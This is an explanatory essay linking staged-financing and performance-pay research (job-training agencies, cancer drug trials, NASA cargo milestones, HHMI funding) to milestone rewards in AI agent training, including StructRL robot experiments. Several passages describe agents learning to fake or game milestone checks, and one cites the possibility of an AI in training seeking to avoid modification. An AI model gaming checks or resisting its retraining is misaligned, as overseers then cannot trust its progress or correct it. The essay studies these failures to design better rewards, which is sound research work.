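### Extra rounds, progress reports and deferred pay

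*Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015) finds that total expected manipulation can be higher or lower over two short rounds than under long-term finance. One possible reason is that an extra round gives the founder another chance to manipulate, but less money may depend on each round. The paper also finds that anti-fraud measures are more effective when they target the first round. Yung (2019), in *Entrepreneurial manipulation with staged financing*, likewise finds that staging can raise or lower manipulation, and that manipulation tends to persist, with behaviour in early rounds affecting the total amount.

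Reviews are harder still when the investor has to rely on the founder's own reports of progress. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) studies a project that needs two breakthroughs. Everyone can see the second, which completes the project, but only the contractor can see the first. The contractor can also secretly divert the money.

With a single fixed deadline, a contractor who has not made the first breakthrough stops working as the deadline approaches, because making both breakthroughs the project needs in the time left is too unlikely. The funder would like to end the project at that point. But if the funder threatens to cut off funding unless the contractor reports progress by a certain date, the contractor will report progress whether or not there has been any.

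Under Green and Taylor's best contract, the funder guarantees funding up to a soft deadline and then asks whether the contractor has made the first of two breakthroughs. A contractor who says yes gets a short, fixed time to finish. A contractor who says no goes on probation, during which the funder may end the project at random until the contractor reports progress. Because pay depends on finishing, a contractor has little to gain from falsely claiming progress, which would leave only a short time to make both breakthroughs. A contractor who has made progress prefers to report it, because the funder might end the project during probation.

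They also find that the funder gains by making reports slightly burdensome to submit, for instance by requiring paperwork. The funder does worse if the contractor can't see the progress either, so the reports are useful even though nobody can verify them.

According to *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, the best contract in models of this kind with a single contractor, including Green and Taylor's, generally defers all payment to the end. But the paper finds that if reaching a milestone also gives information about whether the project is any good, the best contract combines a bonus for the milestone with the prospect of continuing. Its standard example of such a milestone is a prototype. By this argument, an intermediate payment makes most sense at a checkpoint that distinguishes good projects from bad ones, and less at one that only shows that work has been done.

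Deferral matters much less if everyone can see true progress. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) models progress as a quantity that rises with the contractor's hidden effort and also fluctuates randomly. The project ends when progress reaches a target or the funder gives up. The funder can make a single payment at the end, based on the whole history, or use a series of short contracts in which pay is linear in progress, at a rate set by the current marginal value of progress. Both arrangements lead to the same effort.

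Those short contracts closely resemble potential-based shaping. Pay is linear in progress, so a setback lowers it by as much as an equal advance raises it. The pay rate comes from how much the project's value changes with progress, just as the ideal potential is the value of each state. However, the result assumes that the contractor can work more or less but can't make the project look closer to completion than it is.

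Bonatti and colleagues then let the contractor secretly choose a riskier method, which speeds up progress but makes a complete breakdown of the project more likely. The funder tolerates the risk when the project is far from its target. Close to the target, the best contract penalises breakdowns and pays less for progress, even though this reduces effort. Picking the company type with the fewest boxes on the licence form is a risky method of this kind.

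### Work that the measure leaves out

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, similarly concluded about pay in general that tying it strongly to the measured parts of a job draws effort away from the rest. They observed that most jobs consist of several tasks, or of one task with several dimensions, and that employers can measure some of these much better than others. Their model explains why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

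*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* illustrates the problem with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. MIT Sloan's report on Holmström's Nobel lecture describes the same case, noting that teachers whose salaries depend mainly on test scores may spend too little time on skills that are harder to measure, such as creativity. The advice is to weaken the incentive. Students can learn less of what the test leaves out even when their scores are genuine.

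The argument applies only when tasks compete for a limited resource. For teachers this is time, and for a trained agent it is usually the number of steps or the amount of text allowed in a rollout. Suppose an agent working on the licence form has five spare actions. It can use them either to look up the company's registered type, which raises the chance of acceptance by 8 percentage points but earns no milestone reward, or to fill in an optional page, which earns a milestone reward of 0.1. If the final reward is 1, the lookup adds 0.08 to the expected reward, so the agent gets more from filling in the page. If the page's reward were 0.05, it would get more from the lookup. With ten spare actions, it could do both.

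A fixed wage has no useful equivalent in training. A worker on a fixed wage may still do a decent job out of habit or professional pride, but a policy that gets the same reward for every rollout learns nothing from them. The nearest equivalent is to reward only the final outcome, or to keep milestone rewards small relative to the outcome reward. As the previous section showed, small milestone rewards may not help under GRPO when every rollout in a group fails.

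### Where the comparison with training breaks down

Founders and trained agents both receive something of value based on a proxy before anyone knows the result, and both can influence the proxy. In both cases, whoever writes the terms can't specify everything that matters. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare reward specification to an incomplete contract between a designer and an AI. They add that AI agents are optimisers, but we can't be sure what they are optimising. This is one way a trained policy differs from a founder, who wants money and knows it.

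A founder inflates her figures because she expects a review, but an agent can learn to game a check without knowing that it exists. If a rollout happens to put nonsense in a required box and the page check passes it, the update makes the policy more likely to put nonsense in that box again.

Deterrence therefore works differently in training. In Cornelli and Yosha's model, the founder reads the conversion clause and decides not to inflate her interim results, so on the terms in the example the investor never has to punish her. A policy learns to avoid a penalty mainly by incurring it in rollouts. A check that catches one fake in a thousand may deter a cautious founder if the penalty is large enough, but in a training run the penalty may not occur often enough to offset the 999 updates that reward the fake.

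*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that most economic models treat a person's preferences as fixed, whereas training can modify an AI's utility function in response to what the AI does. The agenda also raises the possibility that an AI that knows it is in training may want to avoid being modified. Such an AI would look ahead as the founder does, so the economic models would describe it better.

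Staged contracts also face financial constraints that training does not. Founders must expect enough from a contract to sign it, and investors must expect to get their money back. Laux's conclusion that some manipulation is unavoidable depends on these constraints, because the founder can't afford the exit package that would keep her honest. A developer doesn't have to persuade a policy to take part, and giving it reward costs no money. The developer can also take back every milestone reward after a failure, or make the total negative. Laux's contracts can't do this because they never require the founder to pay. So this argument for tolerating some gaming does not apply to training.

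Exit packages have another drawback, though, which does carry over to agent training. Laux notes that an exit package can reward shirking when low effort makes replacement more likely. A developer could give an agent a similar reward for stopping and reporting that it can't finish, so that it has less reason to fake a milestone. If an honest stop earns 0.2 and finishing earns 1, an agent with less than a 20% chance of finishing does better by stopping. Early in training on a long task, the agent's chances could be that low in nearly every rollout, and an agent that always stops never learns to finish. The next section covers Gustavo Manso's model of pay that tolerates early failure, which deals with a similar tension.

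The economists' usual solution, deferring all pay to the end, is equivalent to outcome reward in agent training. A founder can plan from the day she signs for a payoff eight years away, but a policy can't learn from the final reward until it has earned it. The contract models leave out this learning problem, so they can explain what harm milestone rewards might do, but can't show that a developer would do better without them.

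Repetition mostly helps the developer. An investor sees each company once and may wait years for the result. A developer can run the same task thousands of times, log every action, and resume an attempt from a checkpoint to find out whether a milestone was worth reaching. But the policy also gets thousands of chances to exploit a flaw in the milestone check by accident, and training will reinforce the exploit each time it is rewarded.

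Finally, the threat of abandonment has no exact counterpart in agent training. If a developer ends a rollout or scraps a model, the policy does not lose a company or a job, and training gives it no incentive to avoid this unless reward was still available. In most set-ups, an agent that misses a milestone loses only that milestone's reward and continues the attempt. But a developer can recreate the founder's situation by ending rollouts that miss a checkpoint, perhaps to save computing time. Suppose each of the six pages of the licence form earns a reward of 0.1. If the attempt continues either way, faking page two gains the agent 0.1. If the developer ends every attempt that fails the page-two check, faking it also preserves access to 0.4 from the remaining pages, so the fake is worth up to 0.5 before counting any chance of final success. The reward available after the checkpoint then corresponds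 to B in Laux's formula.

### Predictions that training runs can test

A developer could test this directly by training two copies of an agent with the same milestones, but ending rollouts at failed checkpoints for only one copy. The contract models predict more faking in that copy, concentrated at the checkpoints that end a rollout and increasing with the reward available after them. If both copies fake equally often, the main mechanism in Cornelli and Yosha's model explains little about milestone gaming.

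Laux suggests measuring manipulation in startups by how well early metrics predict eventual outcomes, since manipulation weakens that connection. This is easier in agent training, where a developer can track what share of the rollouts that pass every milestone also succeed in the end. Ordinary learning should raise that share or leave it unchanged. If it falls while milestone completion rises, the agent has probably found ways to pass the checks without doing the work they are meant to verify.

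The factor 1 − a in Laux's formula implies that agents will game milestones most on tasks they are likely to fail. A good test would compare easy and hard tasks for the same model. Comparing weak and strong models could confound the result, because a stronger model may also find it easier to fool a check, meaning a lower k. Y_l, the founder's pay when she survives the review and the company then does badly, corresponds to milestone reward that an agent keeps after failing the whole task. Removing that reward should reduce gaming. A developer can do this by gating, which here means rewarding milestones only in rollouts that eventually succeed, but failed rollouts would then again have no signal.

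Green and Taylor's contract suggests a different use for progress reports. Many agents write summaries of their progress, and an AI judge that relies on those summaries is in the funder's position. The developer could respond to a claim of progress by allowing the agent more steps, and reward only completion. That should produce fewer false claims than rewarding the claim itself, because extra steps are of little use to an agent that is far from finishing.

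The models predict no consistent direction for the effect of adding milestones on gaming, so two experiments that find opposite effects would not contradict each other. The 2015 paper's result on fraud suggests that tightening the first check will reduce total gaming more than tightening the last. The multitask argument predicts, more specifically, that if milestones crowd out useful but unrewarded work, such as looking up the company type, raising the step limit should bring some of that work back. If the agent instead uses the extra steps to collect more milestone reward, the step limit was not why it skipped that work.

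## What the records of startups, drug trials and public contracts show

The contract models predict that people will work on the checkpoint when money depends on it. Testing this requires records of both the checkpoint and the eventual result. Some of the most detailed such records come from American job-training agencies, whose staff had to choose which day to report a result.

### Job-training agencies that timed their results

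In the 1980s and 1990s, local agencies trained poor and unemployed Americans under a federal law, the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). The aim was to raise trainees' long-run earnings. No agency could wait years for that result, so states gave extra funding to agencies that met short-term targets. For roughly the first decade, the main target was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the agency formally closed their case.

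The agency chose when to close each trainee's case, up to 90 days after training ended. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) examines how agencies used this freedom. An agency gained by closing an employed trainee's case immediately and keeping an unemployed trainee's case open in the hope that they would find a job. Barnow and Smith, two economists who reviewed the research on the programme, report that closures peaked on the last day of training for employed trainees and 90 days later for unemployed ones. Courty and Marschke measured the effect in a later chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011). They found that 58.3% of trainees had jobs on the dates the agencies chose, compared with 47.0% on the day training ended.

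An agency might also keep a case open because it is still helping the trainee look for work. The closures at the end of each financial year are harder to explain innocently. Suppose an agency needs a 60% employment rate to receive its award. By the last day of the year it has closed 200 cases, 130 of them with jobs, and 40 unemployed trainees still have open cases. It can close 16 of those cases and stay above 60%, so it keeps the other 24 open until the next year. If 180 of the 200 had found jobs, it could close all 40 and still receive the award. If only 110 had, it could no longer reach 60%, so it would again do best to close all 40 and start the new year without them.

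Courty and Marschke found that agencies did behave this way, closing unemployed trainees' cases sooner towards the end of the year, and sooner still if the agency was far above or below its target.

The timing appears to have hurt trainees as well as changing dates on forms. Courty and Marschke found that agencies were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and that training raised earnings less for people who received it then. It also raised earnings less at agencies that timed their reports more. Barnow and Smith call the apparent cost surprisingly large. The cost is less certain than the timing itself, because the data came from a 16-site study that randomised who was offered training, not how agencies timed their reports. Agencies that delayed most may have been worse run in other ways, and June's trainees may have differed from the rest.

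The government later moved the employment check to three months after the case closed. Courty and Marschke interviewed 11 of the 16 sites about the change. Most said that staff now kept track of former trainees until the third month, and some paid for childcare, transport or clothing during that time. After the check, staff stopped contacting them. Help with childcare may well be useful, but the timing suggests that staff offered it to improve the results of the check.

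The later check still did some good. According to Heckman and colleagues' book, a 2002 study by Marschke found that it encouraged agencies to offer the kinds of training that raise long-term earnings. Around the same time, the government dropped a target for keeping costs low because officials thought it discouraged serious training. Agencies then offered more classroom vocational courses, which were expensive and raised earnings less than the other main kinds of training. The cost target, though it seemed cruder, had been steering agencies away from their least effective service.

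Courty and Marschke also ran a version of the test for manipulation that Laux proposed for startups. They found some evidence that the link between the three-month measures and trainees' earnings gains weakened after those measures began to count towards awards.

That link was probably weak to begin with. Barnow and Smith list seven studies that compared short-term results of this sort with how much programmes helped people. Six found a negative, mixed or negligible relationship. The exception was a study of a programme that gave similar services to similar people. A trainee who finds work quickly might have found it anyway, so an agency can meet its target honestly and still achieve little.

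Gaming does not always do much damage. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied Dutch job-placement contracts as the government moved from paying partly for results to paying only for results. Providers picked easier clients and gamed the terms in other ways, but this had little effect on outcomes. Full payment by results got more of the readily employable clients into jobs, but it did not increase job duration, which the contracts did not pay for.

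### Companies that would not drop a drug

A drug must pass a series of public checkpoints, and the last one, approval, is close to the real goal. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drug candidates that publicly traded companies put into human trials between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials mainly test safety, usually on fewer than 30 people. Phase II trials involve up to a few hundred patients and also test whether the drug works. Phase III trials may involve thousands. For large companies, the three phases cost an estimated $15 million, $24 million and $86 million on average, so the company must decide before each new phase whether to spend more than it did on the last.

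Guedj and Scharfstein compared 139 drug candidates from mature companies with 96 from young companies, defined as those with yearly revenue below $30 million. The young companies typically had no drugs on the market and only one or two in development.

The young companies moved 61% of their candidates from Phase I to Phase II within two years, against 45% for the mature ones, but the young companies' candidates then did worse. On average, tumours shrank in 6% of patients in the young companies' Phase II trials and 12% in the mature companies'. Of the candidates that reached Phase II within two years, the young companies took 14% into Phase III within another three years, and the mature companies took 35%. Regulators eventually approved 8.5% of the young companies' candidates in this group and 28.6% of the mature companies'.

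Guedj and Scharfstein think that managers of young companies are reluctant to drop their only product. Let p be the chance that Phase II succeeds, X the value of the drug if it does, I the cost of the trial, and A what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. Shareholders want the trial to go ahead if

pX − I ≥ A

A manager who would lose a job, or years of specialised knowledge, if the project ended also counts a private benefit b from continuing. The trial then goes ahead if

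pX − I + b ≥ A

If a drug has a 20% chance of being worth $100 million and its trial costs $23 million, continuing is worth −$3 million, so shareholders should stop and take the $2 million sale value. A manager carries on if b, the value they place on staying in business, exceeds the $5 million difference. Managers of a mature company choose among many drugs and keep their jobs whichever they drop, so b matters less. Guedj and Scharfstein add that b could equally stand for over-optimism. The trial records don't show whether a manager who carries on knows the drug is weak or believes in it.

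One might instead suspect that young companies rush into Phase II because the news helps them raise their next round of money. In that case the companies short of cash should rush most. Guedj and Scharfstein divided the young companies at $30 million of cash and found the reverse:

| | Mature | Young, little cash | Young, ample cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates entering Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
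| Moved to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 25.0% | 3.2% |
| Share of all candidates that did both | 15.8% | 12.7% | 2.4% |

The companies with little cash behaved almost like mature ones. They had to persuade outsiders to pay for Phase II, and outsiders are unlikely to pay for a trial they expect to lose money. The companies with ample cash could go ahead without asking anyone. So the need to win the next payment seems to have restrained these managers more than it tempted them. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because a company may hold a lot of cash because it has already talked up a weak drug, and managers of a listed company also have a share price to protect.

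Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation, that young companies are reluctant to stop weak drugs, cannot by itself account for the last row of the table, which follows from their counts. Only 8 of the young companies' 96 candidates reached Phase III, including one of the 41 from companies with ample cash, against 22 of 139 at mature companies. If the young companies had started with equally good drugs and just advanced some weak ones along with the promising ones, their success rate in Phase II would have been lower, but the share of all their candidates reaching Phase III would not. They probably also had worse drugs or ran their trials less well, or they could not raise the much larger sum needed for Phase III.

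Guedj and Scharfstein checked whether young companies were accepting a higher risk of failure for a chance at larger payoffs. The young companies' drugs were about as novel as the mature companies', and adjusting for novelty and market size hardly changed the gap. The young companies' drugs that reached the market also sold less, averaging $12.7 million in the first year against $99.7 million for the mature companies' drugs. That comparison covers only seven drugs from young companies and 17 from mature ones, and larger companies' bigger sales forces may explain some of the difference.

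In *Excess Commitment in R&D*, Guenzel and Liu (2024) found that companies are reluctant to drop drugs even when they have others to work on. Their data cover more than 10,000 trial projects begun between 1985 and 2019, and include the date each company had expected a phase to end. The longer the unexpected delay in one phase, the less likely the company was to stop the project afterwards. An increase in delay of one standard deviation lowered the chance of stopping by 4 percentage points, from a base of 31%. To rule out the explanation that better drugs take longer, Guenzel and Liu looked at delays caused by crowding at the hospitals running the trials, and got a similar result.

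A shortage of alternative drugs did not explain this. The effect was stronger when the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price, and twice as strong when the executive who had begun the phase was still in charge at its end. Guenzel and Liu measured the response to delay, while Guedj and Scharfstein compared kinds of company, so both findings could be right. But Guenzel and Liu's newer study is better designed to identify causes, and it suggests that a personal stake in a project is enough to make people reluctant to stop it.

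Both studies are about people who keep going because they would lose something by stopping, like the Pacman agent that learned to stay alive instead of winning. Neither study found anyone faking a checkpoint. Guedj and Scharfstein left out 65 drug candidates from private companies, partly because venture capital would have complicated the comparison. Private companies are the most likely to receive their money in instalments, so the study provides little evidence about staged financing itself.

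### Instalments for startups

Investors can pay a startup in stages in two ways. They can use the first contract to make later payments conditional on milestones such as a finished prototype, a set number of patents or a set level of revenue. Or they can pay for one round and negotiate the next when the money runs out. Bienz and Hirsch (2005), in *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts*, read the contracts for 464 investment rounds in 290 German companies between 1991 and 2004 to see when investors and founders chose each method.

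Fixed milestones were more common where the founder was likely to be in a weak position at the next negotiation. A founder with half a product and no other source of money has to accept whatever the investor offers. A fixed milestone prevents this, because the investor must pay once the company reaches it. The parties could rely less on fixed milestones when the project was less predictable, since nobody can write a sensible milestone for work whose course is unknown.

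Protecting the founder from the investor has no equivalent in agent training, but the finding on predictability applies there. That finding also makes the records hard to use. If predictable projects get fixed milestones, they may succeed more often because they are predictable, and a simple comparison would attribute that success to the milestones. Bienz and Hirsch studied which contracts people chose, not how the companies fared. They also acknowledge that window dressing reduces the benefits of staging and that their data show only the net effect.

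In the blog post *Milestone Based Investing*, the venture capitalist Fred Wilson argues against paying out an investment in instalments tied to fixed milestones. For example, an investor might promise $3 million in three parts, with the second paid when the product ships and the third when a customer signs. Wilson agrees with the entrepreneur Chris Dixon that the milestones often turn out to be the wrong ones, and the founder then has to renegotiate them or pursue them just to get the money. Wilson prefers smaller rounds, each negotiated when it is needed. This is one experienced investor's opinion, and several of his readers replied that constant fundraising itself distracts from building the company. But his argument does identify a way for milestones to do harm without deceit, which is that a founder can meet the exact terms of a contract that is out of date.

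Whether staging helps a company seems to depend on how well the investor can observe the company by other means. *The Causes And Consequences Of Venture Capital Stage Financing* (Tian, 2011) found that investors who were further from a company used more rounds, with less money in each and less time between them. More staging was associated with a better chance of a stock-market listing, better operating performance in the year of listing and better survival afterwards, but only when the investor was far away.

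One plausible reason is that a nearby investor can visit. Checkpoints would then be most useful to investors who have no better way to follow the work, but those investors are also the easiest to mislead with them. Tian used several statistical methods to account for investors choosing how to stage each deal, but distance can matter in other ways. For example, an investor may accept a faraway company only if it looks unusually good. Nobody recorded window dressing in these companies, so the results can't show how much of it there was, only that it did not cancel the benefits of staging for distant investors.

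### Paying for early results or late ones

All these cases involve rewards for progress along the way. In his 2011 model of innovation, Gustavo Manso considers what happens if early results don't count at all. The worker in the model can use a method known to work fairly well or try a new one that will probably disappoint but might be much better. Trying the new method yields information that is useful only later.

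An invented example with two periods shows the effect of different terms. The standard method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 35% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise it succeeds only 10% of the time. After one try, the worker knows which it is and can go back to the standard method. If each success that counts pays 1, the average pay is:

| Terms | Standard method in both periods | New method first |
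|---|---|---|
| Pay for both periods | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Pay for both periods, dismissal after a failure in the first | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Pay for the second period only | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Trying the new method is barely worthwhile when both periods count. The threat of dismissal makes it a mistake, because the worker is likely to lose the job before using what they learned from the first try. Trying the new method is clearly better when only the second period counts.

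*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) summarises Manso's conclusion that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure and rewards later success. Tolerance alone would encourage the worker to do nothing at first. The later reward prevents this, because a worker who has not explored will have found nothing better to use when results begin to count. The employer also does better by promising not to dismiss the worker after early failure, even if dismissal would look sensible at that point. In this model, timely feedback on early results helps the worker learn sooner when to abandon an idea, but paying for those results can be harmful.

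Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is Pay-For-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. They could make small changes to the previous manager's recipe and location, or move the stand and change the product radically in search of something better. One group got a fixed wage. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, a second group got half the profits from all 20 periods, and a third got half the profits from only the last ten.

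In an experiment described in Chief Learning Officer's *Pay For Performance*, participants paid for their results in the last ten periods finished in the best location 80% of the time, compared with 60% for those on a fixed wage and 40% for those paid for their results in every period. Paying for early results was therefore worse for finding the best location than not paying for results at all. In further versions, the threat of dismissal also reduced innovation, and a payment on dismissal partly offset this effect, which fits the economists' case for exit packages.

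Because Ederer and Manso assigned the pay terms, the differences between groups can't come from ambitious people choosing ambitious contracts. The behaviour of the participants who got half of all profits is harder to explain. They would have earned most by maximising total profit, so if exploring raised total profit, they earned less than they could have. Manso's explanation is that they were too anxious to get things right from the start. A policy in training has no such anxiety, but it can still settle on a modest strategy before it has tried a better one. The experiment is also small and artificial. A replication based in China, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, began in March 2025 with a planned end date of April 2026. Its registry entry lists it as ongoing and gives no results.

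Azoulay and colleagues compared two ways of funding American biologists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund specific projects, typically for three to five years, and expect the promised results before they renew a grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people. It appoints them for five years, usually renews them at least once, lets them change direction and reviews them leniently the first time. Scientists who lose the appointment still get two years of funding while they wind down their work.

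The NIH's approach can discourage good long shots. In 1980 Mario Capecchi applied to the NIH with three projects, and reviewers advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the grant on it anyway. It worked within four years, and he later shared a Nobel prize for the resulting work. By his own account, his funding would have ended if he had failed. We rarely hear from scientists who took the same gamble and lost, so the case shows that the pressure existed but not how often resisting it was a mistake.

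Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI scientists with NIH-funded winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, before and after the HHMI appointments. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists. They estimate that HHMI support raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. It also led to 35% more "flops", meaning papers cited less than anything the scientist had published before the appointment.

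HHMI scientists moved into newer topics and further from their own earlier work, which is better evidence of exploration than their flops. Azoulay and colleagues see the flops as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks, and not just that HHMI had picked rising stars. But a scientist who publishes 39% more papers of the same kind should also have about 39% more flops. As a share of all papers, flops hardly changed, while top papers became roughly 40% more common.

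Selection could still explain part of HHMI's advantage, because the institute chooses people it expects to do exceptionally well, and its panels notice some things that don't appear in a publication record. Its scientists also get more freedom, better feedback and more prestige, any of which could produce more highly cited papers. The study supports HHMI's whole package over the NIH's, but can't isolate the effect of delaying the judgement.

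Azoulay and colleagues mention two other studies with similar findings. Lerner and Wulf found that companies that gave their heads of research more long-term pay produced more heavily cited patents, while short-term incentives made no difference. Tian and Wang found that startups were more innovative when their investors were more tolerant of failure.

This evidence counts against milestone rewards in agent training when the agent still has to discover a good route and the milestones would reward the one their author already knew. It is weaker evidence for rewarding the agent only at the end, because a policy can't learn from a success it has never had, whereas Capecchi could work towards one.

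### A cargo programme that paid by milestone

Milestone payments have also worked on a long and difficult project. In 2006 NASA began paying private companies to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. Traditional contracts had often covered a company's costs plus a fee, however long the work took. NASA instead agreed a list of milestones with each company and a fixed payment for each one. A company that missed a milestone was not paid for it, and one that overspent had to cover the extra cost itself.

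SpaceX earned $396 million this way and Orbital Sciences $288 million. SpaceX's capsule reached the station in May 2012 and Orbital's in September 2013. A third company, Rocketplane Kistler, failed to raise the private money its agreement required. NASA ended the agreement in 2007, having paid about $32 million of a possible $207 million.

The milestones verified different things. Some required a company to raise private finance, which confirmed that other investors were willing to risk their money. Some were design reviews, which confirmed that the plans satisfied the engineers who read them. A company might get a doubtful design through a review by presenting it well, but good presentation can't help it pass the milestones that tested engines and other hardware. The last milestones were demonstration flights, and the final one, a delivery to the station, was nearly the same as the goal.

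The companies also had good reasons to care about more than the next payment. They were spending their own money alongside NASA's, and they would have wasted it on a design that passed its reviews but never flew. In 2008, NASA awarded the two companies contracts for regular cargo flights worth about $3.5 billion, roughly five times what they earned from development milestones. These sums are revenue, not profit, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the incentives, but a company still had far more to gain from a working spacecraft than from milestone payments for one that didn't work.

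The programme had no comparison group, so it can't show that milestone payments caused the success. NASA chose the companies, and SpaceX in particular wanted to build rockets whether or not NASA paid for each step. The milestones did not keep the work on schedule, and SpaceX made its first delivery more than two years later than originally planned. NASA also added $118 million to each company's agreement, tied to new milestones, many of them for extra testing.

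## Experiments that vary the number, timing and size of milestone rewards

A developer can change an agent's milestones, keep everything else the same and train again, whereas NASA could run its cargo programme only once. In *StructRL*, Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments with robots in simulated kitchens. They varied how many milestones each task had, when during a movement the robot earned the reward, and how much reward the milestones could give.

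### How StructRL rewards a milestone

The policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm on a mobile base. The kitchens come from *RoboCasa365* (2026), a simulator with 365 everyday tasks and 2,500 kitchens. Yin and colleagues used 16 multi-skill tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, with horizons of 800 to 2,900 movement steps.

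The experiments started from GR00T-N1.5, a model that had learned from human demonstrations and succeeded in 38.6% of attempts. It was then trained for 100 rounds of 512 rollouts each, using PPO (proximal policy optimization). In PPO, a second network helps estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, so a reward can be credited to the actions that led up to it.

Before training, a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, divided each task into subtasks. For packing a lunch, these were opening the box, adding the chicken and the apple in either order, and closing the box. The prompt limited subtasks to those that the simulator could check with a yes or no and that represented real progress. This ruled out "approach the box", which has no clear point of completion, and "open the gripper", which the robot may also do in a failed attempt. Fixed rules then turned each subtask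 into a test of the simulator's state, such as whether the chicken is in the box, so ordinary code detected the milestones.

The robot acts in chunks of 16 movement steps. Its reward for chunk k is

r_k = (sum of λ_i over the milestones i it newly completes in chunk k) + (2 if the whole task succeeds in chunk k)

Each milestone pays at most once, and only if the robot has already completed all its prerequisites. Because of this prerequisite gate, a robot that closes an empty lunch box earns nothing for it. The amount depends on speed:

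λ_i = β ÷ (1 + T ÷ T_d)

Here β is 0.6 in the main experiments, and T is the number of chunks since the last rewarded milestone. T_d is the average time human demonstrators took to complete the milestone once its prerequisites were in place. If demonstrators took an average of 10 chunks to add the chicken after opening the box, a robot that also takes 10 earns 0.3, one that takes 5 earns 0.4, and one that takes 30 earns 0.15.

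The gate requires only that the robot has completed each prerequisite at some point. A robot could add the chicken, take it out again, add the apple and still earn the reward for closing the box. Hu and colleagues used a stricter gate for their computer tasks, in which a step's score cannot exceed the current score of any of its prerequisites. An agent that undoes early work therefore also loses credit for the steps that depend on it.

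Most of StructRL's benefit came from having milestones at all. Yin and colleagues added the parts of the reward one at a time and evaluated each policy three times:

| Reward | Average success, kitchen tasks | Average success, tabletop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 41.3% | 91.2% |
| Plus 0.3 per milestone, in any order | 47.4% | 94.7% |
| Plus payment by speed | 47.9% | 95.9% |
| Plus the prerequisite gate | 49.2% | 96.4% |

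The tabletop tasks come from a second benchmark, LIBERO-Long. On the kitchen tasks, the full version's score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across evaluations, so the small gains there from speed and gating could be due to chance. Calibrating the speed rule badly was clearly harmful. When Yin and colleagues replaced the demonstrators' times with an equal share of the task's horizon for each milestone, success on the kitchen tasks fell to 43.1%, lower than with a fixed reward.

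### From one milestone to 52

Yin and colleagues varied the number of milestones by splitting existing ones into finer steps. In one task, a robot has to put a chicken drumstick and a vegetable in a bowl and then put the bowl in the fridge. At the lowest setting, the robot earned a milestone reward only for getting the chicken into the bowl. The next setting added rewards for getting the vegetable into the bowl and for putting the bowl in the fridge. A further setting added a reward for grasping each of the three objects, for a total of six milestone rewards.

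At the highest setting, which averaged 52 milestones per task, each of those six became 10 or 11 checks. The robot earned rewards as its gripper came within a series of shrinking distances of the chicken, then for touching the chicken, closing its fingers, holding it steady and lifting it. It earned more for approaching the bowl, holding the chicken above it, lowering the chicken, getting it inside and letting go. The same sequence then repeated with the vegetable.

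The second column of the table below gives the approximate total milestone reward for a robot working at the demonstrators' pace, at 0.3 per milestone. The reward for finishing is always 2.

| Average milestones per task | Total milestone reward | Success, all tasks | Success, longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.2% | 25.1% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 45.9% | 32.2% |
| 2.4 | 0.7 | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 50.4% | 37.3% |
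| 10 | 3.0 | 46.6% | 34.1% |
| 14 | 4.2 | 44.1% | 29.9% |
| 29 | 8.7 | 43.6% | 30.1% |
| 52 | 15.6 | 37.6% | 26.9% |

A single milestone per task produced more than half of the largest gain. With 52 milestones, success was lower than with outcome reward alone, which counts as distortion by the definition used here. Success was also slightly below the model's 38.6% before this training, despite 51,200 practice attempts.

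The gap between 52 milestones and none is only 2.6 points, and each score in the table comes from one trained policy. Yin and colleagues describe the repeats they report as repeated evaluations, which measure random variation in testing but not in training. The fall from 50.4% to 37.6% is far too large to be explained by variation in testing. It is less certain that a second training run would again put the peak at five milestones, since the policies with 2.4 and 5 did almost equally well.

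Yin and colleagues emphasise that too many milestones reduce success more on longer tasks. When the number of milestones rose from 5 to 52, the success rate fell by about 28% in relative terms on the longest tasks and about 18% on the shortest. Compared with no milestones, however, 52 milestones lowered success on the shortest tasks from 60.3% to 54.0% and raised it slightly on the longest. This may be because agents learn so little from outcome reward on very long tasks that even poor milestones do no harm.

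The settings with more milestones also used different kinds of milestones. To reach 52 milestones, Yin and colleagues had to drop their usual filters and reward movements such as approaching an object, which the robot can complete without getting any closer to success. They therefore ran two more experiments that kept the number of milestones fixed.

### Paying too early or too late

The first experiment kept each task's five milestones and the order of the steps, but rewarded the robot earlier in each movement. For a task that involves picking up a straw, the original check passed when the robot had grasped the straw, and the new one passed earlier in the same grasping motion. It moved 78 of the 80 checks across the 16 tasks, by an average of 3.1 chunks, or about 50 movement steps. Success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.8 across three evaluations.

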